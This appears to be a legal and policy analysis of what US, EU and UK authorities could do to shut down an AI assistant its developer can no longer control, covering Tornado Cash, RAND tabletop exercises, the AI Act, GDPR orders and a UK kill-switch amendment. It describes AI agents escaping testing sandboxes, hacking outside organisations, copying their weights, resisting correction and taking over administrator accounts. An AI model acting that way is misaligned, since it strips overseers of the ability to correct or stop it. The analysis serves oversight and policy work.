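The nearest legal precedent for a system with no controlling owner involves money laundering through Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell whose is whose. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that work automatically when someone sends them money. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change or remove the main contracts, and Ethereum's thousands of computers have kept running them since.

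In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million that a North Korean hacking group had stolen. The website went offline, the code-sharing platform GitHub removed the project's files, and companies that connected users to Ethereum blocked access. Usage dropped sharply, but the contracts kept working for anyone who knew how to reach them.

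Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury with the backing of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They lost in a Texas district court but won on appeal in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. The Treasury had imposed the sanctions under IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, which lets officials block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could stop others from using them, and so nobody could own them. The judges acknowledged the danger from North Korean hackers, but said it was up to Congress to update a law written before such software existed. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

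A developer might cite this ruling to argue that an AI system outside anyone's control isn't property either. The argument would probably fail in case B. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control deliberately and permanently, whereas the assistant's developer still claims the weights, collects the subscriptions and wants to regain control. A farmer still owns a bull that has escaped. The hosts can also exclude everyone from the assistant by cutting power to their machines, while nobody could block access to the smart contracts.

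Case C is closer, but copies of a model still sit on machines that someone owns. The ruling concerned one word in one statute, covered only the contracts that nobody could alter, and binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It did not prevent courts from giving orders to people. The ruling would matter most for a model that ran across a network like Ethereum, where switching off one computer would not stop it. Even then, the government might direct its orders at the companies that provide access, since such companies did most to make the sanctions effective.

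Prosecutors can also bring a civil forfeiture case against property itself, such as a server, without finding a responsible person to sue. They must still connect the property to a crime, and an innocent owner can get it back.

Prosecutors can still charge people who built software they can no longer control. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the two more serious charges. The threat of prison might make other developers keep a way to shut their software down, but it can't restore that ability once it is gone.

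### What simulated officials found they could not do

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how well the US government might cope if the legal conditions for action were clearly met. For their RAND report, *Infinite Potential*, they ran a two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, many from RAND.

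The scenario opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible until the second half, set a week later, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide, with no known motive.

Players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If an AI system had acted alone, they wanted China's help to contain it, and they could hardly do both. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. All four groups also wanted to shut down selected systems, but they did not know which ones, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or what else it would break.

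Participants thought the government's ability to shut down such systems was poor. The government would depend on private companies, some of them foreign, for access to the machines, information about what the AI was doing, and many of the experts who could analyse it. Participants wanted a detailed plan and said the government had neither made one nor built the means to carry it out. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far.

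The exercise did not examine particular legal powers, although two groups raised civil-rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many products. Its results reflect what informed people expect after two hours' thought, which is weaker evidence than a real test of government systems. Still, it suggests that a perfect statute would not have helped these players much, because they did not know whom to call or what to ask for, even in a scenario with deaths, an attack and presidential attention.

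RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a later series of exercises that points to the same weakness in case C. In three sessions, senior officials played cabinet members facing criminals who were misusing a government-backed AI model. The organisers then introduced an equally capable rival model whose weights anyone could download, and the officials lost the leverage they had had over the first model.

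In case A, a judge could order the developer to switch the assistant off, but only if someone had a legal claim, and losing control alone probably would not create one. In case B, American courts could order the hosts to act or let police seize the virtual servers, though it would be quicker if a host agreed to disconnect the assistant. In case C, investigators with probable cause of a crime could use Rule 41 to reach copies on hacked American computers. Copies that people were running willingly would be much harder to reach, and an American warrant would not cover copies on machines known to be abroad.

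## What can the European Union and its member states order?

Some of the invented assistant's servers are in Ireland, where European law applies to them directly. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can have a model taken off the EU market. The risks the Act covers include loss of control, so officials wouldn't have to wait for an injury. But the Commission's powers over models bind only the developer, and they include no express power to suspend a model during an investigation. Data-protection authorities can move faster. In 2023, Italy's authority forced ChatGPT offline within about a day.

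### Taking a model off the market

The Act has separate rules for the assistant's trained model and for the service that people use. The model is a "general-purpose AI model", which the Commission supervises through its AI Office. The service is an "AI system" built on that model.

The strictest rules for models concern "systemic risk", roughly the danger that a very capable model could do large-scale damage across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as it would for any leading assistant. The preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks. The developer must assess and reduce such risks, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. None of the American laws in the previous sections clearly requires a developer to guard against losing control of its model.

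The reporting duty is less useful here. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). An incident is serious only if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The assistant has caused none of these. Its developer would still have to assess the risk of an uncorrectable model, but could argue that it had no incident to report.

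If the AI Office became suspicious anyway, it could take the following steps. The times are estimates because the Act sets hardly any deadlines for the Commission.

| Step | Condition | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for information (Article 91) | The Commission wants to check whether the developer is complying | Weeks |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information was insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk | Weeks to months |
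| Request measures to reduce the risk (Article 93) | The evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Weeks |
| Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The request is "necessary and appropriate" | At least 10 working days for the developer to respond, or less if the matter is urgent |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The developer intentionally or negligently ignored a request | Months, then perhaps years in court |

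Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office talk to the developer informally before the Commission sends a formal request. Under Article 92, the office must consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model, and the Commission can then demand access through the programming interface or to the source code. An independent panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the office an alert. In case A, the evaluation would be fairly simple, because the evaluators could ask the engineers to change the model's behaviour and see whether it changed.

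Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request measures against a systemic risk. Read literally, the article lets the Commission request the harsher step of withdrawing the model without an evaluation, as soon as it thinks this necessary. A developer would reply that EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and that a harsher measure can't need less evidence than a milder one. Judges would probably accept that argument in an ordinary case, but the literal reading gives the Commission a way to act quickly in an emergency.

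Article 93 doesn't provide for an interim order, so the Commission would have to request the withdrawal itself and rely on an exception in EU product law that lets officials act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases. In theory it could do this within days, but in a contested case, several months from first suspicion to withdrawal is more realistic. The AI Office might also prefer to negotiate, because the Commission can accept a developer's promises to reduce the risk, make them binding and close the matter.

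The Commission requests measures, but a developer that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. Going to court doesn't suspend a decision unless the judges separately agree to suspend it.

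These powers fit case A reasonably well and case B badly. The articles on models give the Commission no authority over hosts, and a developer that has tried everything to stop its model could argue that it did not disobey intentionally or negligently. The Commission might still fine it for failing to prevent the loss of control, but a fine would not stop the servers. The powers also apply to supply to the EU market rather than to machines in the EU, so a developer could comply by blocking European users while the data centre in Ireland kept serving American users.

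### The assistant as a dangerous product

The Act's approach to AI systems borrows from European product-safety law, which officials use to remove products such as toys and toasters from shops. Article 79 applies when a national authority has "sufficient reason" to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system and, if it breaks the Act's rules, tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority must impose its own provisional ban or restriction. The measure counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months. If one does, the Commission consults both sides and reviews the measure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 81 Union Safeguard Procedure*.

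This procedure is the closest the Act comes to an interim order, but it may not cover the assistant. A passage of the preamble reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial edition of the Act, limits the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break transparency rules and also present a risk. "High-risk" refers to particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and does not describe a general assistant. For the procedure to apply, the assistant would also have to break a rule. Another article lets authorities act against a system that complies fully but is still dangerous, but only if it is high-risk.

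Article 14 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to let a human supervisor interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A developer in case B would plainly be in breach if its assistant were high-risk. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

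The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, from 2 August 2026, for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include the invented assistant. An Irish regulator with evidence against the assistant would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to. National authorities still supervise other companies that use the assistant, so the Irish regulator could act against a recruitment firm that relied on it.

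If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach involving one of these systems, it can now open an investigation, enter the company's premises in the EU and demand explanations from staff. It can also seal the premises, but only for as long as the inspection requires. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and then give it a "reasonable period" to comply. For each day of delay after that, it can charge the company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

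It also has a less obvious power under a 2019 regulation on product checks. If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, a market authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the website or app through which people reach a product. A risk can count as serious even if its effects are not immediate, so the power could apply to an assistant that has hurt nobody so far. Blocking access this way wouldn't depend on the developer. The authority must first have asked the company to change the website or app itself. Lawyers would dispute whether the power covers a service that breaks no specific rule of the AI Act.

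### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act's duties on systemic risk are short and general. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, spells them out for developers who choose to sign it. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control broadly enough to include case A, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed as possible causes.

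Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, they must reduce the risk before going further. The listed measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The developer in case A would find it hard to argue that the risk was acceptable, because its engineers have lost the ability to modify the model. As a signatory, it would have promised to take voluntarily the steps that the Commission could otherwise request.

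The Code also adds deadlines to the duty to report incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying its own weights elsewhere. Case C would therefore require a report even if the copies had done no harm, while Case A might not require one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta refused. The Omnibus notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that signing one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher at Trinity College Dublin, still thinks regulators should check whether companies keep these commitments. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that withdrawing a model is a limited remedy because a company can say it has shut one model down and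 is now using another.

### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

The assistant is on sale, so its developer could not claim to be doing research. The real incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of general-purpose models excludes those used only for research and development before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, argues that these provisions together leave unreleased models outside the safety duties, because lawmakers had finished products in mind.

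The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties, including those on loss of control, apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that a company only uses internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers some support, explaining that a developer can place a model on the market by using it in its own system, and that the exception for purely internal uses does not extend to models with systemic risk.

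That argument works better for a model that employees use every day than for one that is still being tested. Testing "in real world conditions" falls outside the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an agent's escape from a sandbox to the internet is unplanned. The companies therefore have the stronger argument about models that were never on sale. OpenAI's position is mixed because a version of one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was on the market, but a research-only model played the larger part.

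The same uncertainty affects reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. According to Soares, Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not report an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

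The best time to stop a model is before anyone depends on it, but if the exemption covers testing, the Commission can withdraw a model only after the public has started using it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. By the end of August, the office had sent its first formal information requests, which went to more than 30 companies, according to Huxiu. The questions covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor the use of their models.

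In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

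On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission took that view, it would be adopting the broad reading of the Act that many lawyers doubt.

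Nearly five months after the Hugging Face incident, the Commission had not opened a formal case. OpenAI had shut the models down itself in July, which removed the urgency, and the AI Office was using its powers for the first time. The office would presumably move faster against a system that was still running, but it has not yet shown that it can, and a 36-person unit would struggle to evaluate an unfamiliar model quickly. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers but needs more staff, expertise and political backing to "act immediately".

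### Rules for very large platforms

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, expressly lets the European Commission issue interim orders, a power the AI Act's rules on models do not expressly include. The Commission can issue these orders to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and an initial review of the evidence suggests a breach.

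The European Commission nearly suspended a TikTok rewards scheme in April 2024. TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, without first assessing whether this might be addictive. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce a risk assessment. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, and two days later TikTok suspended them itself. In August the company made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

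This is a more encouraging precedent than anything under the AI Act so far. The rewards programme worked as TikTok had designed it, and the Commission acted because a risk assessment was missing, before anyone had proved harm. But the same rules may not cover the invented assistant, which has 50 million users worldwide and so probably fewer than 45 million in the EU. It also may not count as a platform or a search engine, since it writes its own answers, although an assistant that also searches the web might.

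Two other parts of the law are of limited use here. A national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to an online service for four weeks at a time, but only as a last resort, after a breach has continued, caused serious harm and involved a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The regulator must invite comments for at least two weeks before it goes to court. Under a separate crisis mechanism, when extraordinary events seriously threaten public security or public health, the Commission can require very large platforms to assess and limit their contribution to the threat for up to three months, with one possible extension. The platform chooses the measures, so the Commission can't use the mechanism to order a shutdown.

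### Banning the use of personal data

The fastest power in this section comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and does not mention AI models. It allows a national data-protection authority to ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. An assistant can hardly answer a question without processing what the user typed, along with an account name and an internet address, so such a ban in practice suspends the service.

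An authority could lawfully impose the ban only in response to a breach of data-protection law, not simply because the assistant seemed dangerous. Loss of control might well cause such a breach. In case A, the developer may be unable to correct false information that its assistant gives about people, who have a right to have it corrected. In case B, if the system has replaced the administrator accounts, the developer can no longer guarantee the security of its users' data and would probably have to notify the authority within 72 hours.

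Companies that operate across the EU normally deal with one lead authority, which for American technology firms is usually Ireland's. In urgent cases another authority can impose measures in its own country for three months. A board of all the national authorities largely decides whether they last longer. In 2021 Hamburg's regulator barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, but the board found too little proof of a breach or of urgency to extend the order. When Norway restricted Meta's targeted advertising in 2023, the board extended the ban across the whole European Economic Area.

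Ireland's Data Protection Commission can also ask the High Court for an urgent order suspending data processing. It first used this power in August 2024 against X, the social network, which was training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts. X agreed within days to stop using the data while the case continued, and in September it made the promise permanent.

The GDPR also applies to companies that handle data on someone else's behalf, such as cloud hosts. The Irish host has its own legal duty to keep the data secure, including the data of users outside Europe. In case B, the Irish authority could argue that the host can't meet that duty while an uncontrolled system has administrator access, and order the host to stop handling the data. The host would reply that its own machines were secure and that its customer, the developer, was at fault. That might be true if the system controlled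 only the developer's accounts, so the authority would need evidence that the danger extended to the data handling the host is responsible for.

### What Italy did to ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has used this kind of ban against two chat assistants. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of some subscribers. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Its president issued the order alone under an emergency procedure. At the time, OpenAI had no office in the EU, so the Garante did not have to wait for another country's regulator to act.

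The Garante's legal grounds went beyond the leak. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about real people and did nothing to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March, the day the order became public.

On 11 April, after talks with the company, the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish a proper privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training and have errors corrected or deleted, and ask users to confirm their age. It had to introduce a stronger age check by the end of September. OpenAI said it could not yet correct individual facts inside the model, so the Garante accepted deletion as an alternative. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after a four-week absence. This is a precedent for case A because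 a European regulator let an assistant return although its developer could not correct it in every respect.

The case continued long after the service was back. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. An emergency order can therefore take a service offline for a month before any judge considers whether the regulator was right about the law.

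The second order was even faster but achieved less. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a newly popular assistant, what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante banned them from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but at least some people could still use the website. DeepSeek had also published its model weights, so other companies could keep running the model on their own machines.

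In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using a notice procedure in the Digital Services Act. The procedure can be used without the developer's help, but a notice is not an order, because the app store only has to review it and decide for itself.

The Italian orders show that a European regulator can suspend a popular assistant overnight, even while it works normally for its users. The Garante objected to what OpenAI and DeepSeek did with people's data, not to any loss of control, and both companies could switch their services off. OpenAI complied because it was able to and wanted to return to the Italian market. DeepSeek had less reason to obey, and a developer in case B would be unable to.

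### Orders to banks and hosts

European financial regulators can also make financial firms stop using the assistant. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their technology suppliers and plan how to leave the ones they rely on for important functions. If EU authorities have designated a supplier as critical, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service until the supplier has dealt with the risks.

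The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. If one of these cloud companies hosted the assistant and sold it to banks, a regulator might order the banks to stop using that service. The process would be slow, because the EU authorities must first make recommendations to the supplier and give it time to respond. The order would also apply only to financial customers, so others could continue using the service.

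A 2022 directive on network security, known as NIS2, lets national authorities give binding instructions to cloud and data-centre companies, as well as to hospitals, power companies and other essential services. These instructions can include the measures needed to prevent or remedy a security incident, meaning anything that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An AI system's takeover of administrator accounts would very likely count as an incident, so an authority could plausibly instruct the company hosting the system to isolate the machines.

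In case A, where nobody has broken into anything, the authority would have a much weaker argument. Another obstacle is practical: NIS2 works through national law, and many countries, including Ireland, missed the October 2024 deadline for passing it. A cloud company generally falls under the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment, which may not be where the servers are.

In case A, the Commission could request the model's withdrawal, and a data-protection authority could ban the processing of Europeans' data much sooner if it found a breach. The developer could obey either order by blocking European users. In case B, officials would have to turn to the Irish host or ask internet companies to block access. For the host, network-security instructions would probably be the best fit. None of this would bind the hosts in the United States and the United Kingdom. In case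 C, the same powers could stop copies on known European hosts' machines and block public websites that offered access to other copies, but copies held privately or outside the EU would keep running.

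## What can the British government do, and why did it reject a shutdown power?

The invented assistant's third host is in the United Kingdom, where EU orders have no force. British ministers have emergency powers that, unlike most of the American ones, don't require a war or a foreign enemy. In theory, ministers could use these powers to close a data centre within a day. But the laws that grant them, passed two decades ago, don't require data centres to prepare for such an order. In 2026 a group of MPs and peers tried to add a dedicated shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. The government refused, and proposed powers to investigate AI developers and to make essential services drop risky suppliers.

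### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws before Parliament approves them. The King formally makes these "emergency regulations" on his ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare counts only if it involves death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of transport, communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The cause may be outside the UK.

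The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. Ministers must also urgently need the regulations to prevent, control or limit its effects, because existing law would be too slow or might not work well enough.

Regulations can then do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating property and banning particular activities. A minister could order British hosts to switch the assistant off, and authorise officials to do it if the hosts refused. The regulations must be proportionate, and they cannot amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. Judges can strike them down. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones.

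Ministers can act before any damage occurs, but the main difficulty is that they need grounds to expect serious damage soon. A useful assistant that doesn't respond to its engineers' commands isn't enough. Ministers would have a much better case if hospitals relied on the assistant to check drug doses and tests showed that it had started making mistakes.

No government has used Part 2. In March 2020 ministers responded to Covid-19 with public-health law and a new Act of Parliament, arguing that they had had enough warning to legislate normally. That precedent might make it harder to justify using Part 2 after a loss of control, because a government that considered and rejected a shutdown power in 2026 would struggle to say that the need for one had taken it by surprise.

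### Suspending a network or service

Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 is simpler to use. A minister can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network, a communications service or "associated facilities", and Ofcom must comply. The minister must have reasonable grounds for believing that this is necessary to protect the public from a threat to public safety or health, or in the interests of national security. The suspension lasts indefinitely unless the direction sets an end date. The company can argue its case only afterwards, and disobeying is a criminal offence.

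This test is much easier to meet than section 706's test for closing wire facilities in the United States. A threat is enough, even if nobody has been hurt. But lawyers would argue about whom the power covers, as they would in the United States. The assistant itself probably falls outside the section, because the Act excludes services that supply content from its definition of a communications service.

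It is less clear whether a minister could restrict the host. Associated facilities include those that make it possible to provide other services over a network, and a data centre that runs an online assistant arguably does that. The host would argue that Parliament meant things like masts, ducts and exchange buildings. If the host won, a minister could still restrict the internet providers that carry the assistant's traffic, but that would block access only in Britain.

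### Court orders under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 also lets Ofcom act through the courts. If an online service keeps breaking its duties under the Act, Ofcom can ask a judge to make other companies stop supporting it, for example by withdrawing payment services or advertising. If that wouldn't be enough, the judge can order companies to impede access to the service. The Act gives internet providers and app stores as examples, but its definition covers any facility whose provider can withdraw it in a way that impedes British users' access, which arguably includes hosting. In urgent cases, the judge can make an interim order before Ofcom has finished its investigation.

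The duties, however, concern illegal content and the protection of children. An assistant that gives lawful answers to adults doesn't breach them just because its developer can't retrain it. The Act may not apply to the assistant, since Parliament wrote it for search engines, pornography sites and services where users see one another's content. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

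Ofcom has had some success without a court order. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X, whose Grok chatbot had been producing sexualised images of real people, and X restricted the feature within days. That case involved victims, and X could still control Grok.

Britain's data-protection regulator also has a version of the power that Italy used against ChatGPT. It can order a company to stop processing personal data, with as little as 24 hours' notice if the matter is urgent. In October 2023 it threatened to issue such an order over Snapchat's chatbot because Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children. It dropped the case the next year after Snap produced a better assessment. As in the rest of Europe, the regulator can use this power only if the company has broken data-protection law.

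### How a cybersecurity bill became an argument about AI

Britain's general cybersecurity rules date from its EU membership. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 to update them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would regulate large data centres as essential services, alongside hospitals, power companies and water suppliers. Many of the companies that host AI models in Britain would answer to a cybersecurity regulator for the first time.

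Ministers did not want the bill to be specifically about AI. In February 2026, an MP proposed amendments about AI to the bill's rules on reporting incidents. The minister replied that they would give "undue priority" to one source of risk. He said the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government was dealing with AI risks "primarily at the point of use" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*).

That spring the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), which would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He worked on it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs backed it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, plus one independent. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel says that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

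The Commons debated the bill on 16 June and sent it to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the clause there in August with some changes, which appear in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

| | Sobel's NC12 | Clement-Jones's version |
|---|---|---|
| What a minister could shut down | A data centre, or an AI system that it uses or deploys | A data centre, or an AI system deployed on a substantial scale |
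| Addressee | Data-centre operators | Data-centre operators and AI providers |
| Trigger | An AI system has helped to compromise a relevant computer system, and this poses a "catastrophic risk" | The same |
| Parliament | A report within seven days, then a debate in each House | The same |
| Preparation | Shutdown equipment, a secure line to the minister, regular drills, and a review before restarting | The same, for AI providers too |
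| Penalty | An offence with no stated penalty | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both |
| If the company fails to comply | Officials could close premises or turn systems off themselves | The same |
| Court review | The High Court could confirm, change or cancel what officials had done, or order compensation | The same |

### What the shutdown clause would and wouldn't have done

NC12's most useful feature is that its orders would go to the host, so it could work when the developer can no longer shut the system down. Hosts would also have to install the means to shut a system down and practise using them. Existing law imposes no such duty, and an emergency order to a host that has never rehearsed a shutdown could easily go wrong. Players in RAND's American exercises also worried about the lack of preparation.

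The trigger is harder to meet. Under *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that security or operations had already been compromised. The catastrophe itself need not have happened yet. A "reasonable likelihood" of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services would be enough, as would a similar risk to national security or to human life on a large scale.

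The clause doesn't define an operational compromise. If a hospital trust ran its appointments through the assistant, a minister might argue that having a component nobody can correct compromises the trust's systems, while the developer would say that the appointments were running well.

Both versions have gaps in the drafting. Under both, regulations "may" create the shutdown power, so even after Parliament passed the clause, ministers would not have the power until they wrote those regulations. The offence covers breaching the duty to prepare but does not expressly cover disobeying a shutdown order, though regulations could probably fix that. The special right to go to the High Court applies when officials turn off a system themselves, so a host that only received an order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. Some cross-references in Clement-Jones's Lords version are also wrong,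 including the one to the High Court.

Clement-Jones's main improvement is to cover AI providers, which he defines as anyone who makes AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. An American developer with many British users would seem to qualify, but a British court might struggle to punish it if it had no staff or property in the country.

### Why the government said no

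At the start of September, peers called for a shutdown power, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Cabinet Office rejected it on 11 September, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, interpreted this as opposition to any new last-resort power for the state.

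The amendments concerned data centres in Britain and, in the Lords version, services offered to people there. The Cabinet Office is right that no British minister can turn off a model running in Virginia, but the amendments didn't depend on that power. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, had already made the supporters' argument that a country unable to "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil isn't truly sovereign over AI. He gave the example of attackers using British data centres to launch cyberattacks.

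A better argument against the power is the damage a shutdown could do. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs in June that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Another MP, Victoria Collins, said that more than half of central government organisations keep over 60% of their systems in the cloud. If a minister closed a large data centre to stop one AI system, hospitals and tax offices might go offline too. NC12 would let a minister shut down a single AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running, but only if the host knew which machines ran the system and could isolate them, which drills would help to establish.

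Others complained that the power would not do enough. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the view that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. Onwurah made a similar point in June, citing the American order that had cut foreigners off from Fable 5 four days earlier. A British shutdown power would not have helped British users keep access to the model.

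In a severe enough emergency, ministers could probably order a host to shut down under the 2004 Act, although supporters of the amendments sometimes imply that ministers would be powerless without them. NC12 would have added clearer authority and, more importantly, preparation. The government could have accepted the drills and equipment without the rest of the clause, and its one-line public answer doesn't explain why it didn't.

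### What ministers proposed instead

The government hadn't ruled out every kind of restriction. A week before it rejected a shutdown power, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced a package of measures. He told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could protect essential services against "loss of control risks" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He mentioned reporting near misses and learning from incidents, but not a shutdown power. He also said officials were "developing our plans" for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, so Britain still had no finished plan three months after the Hugging Face break-in.

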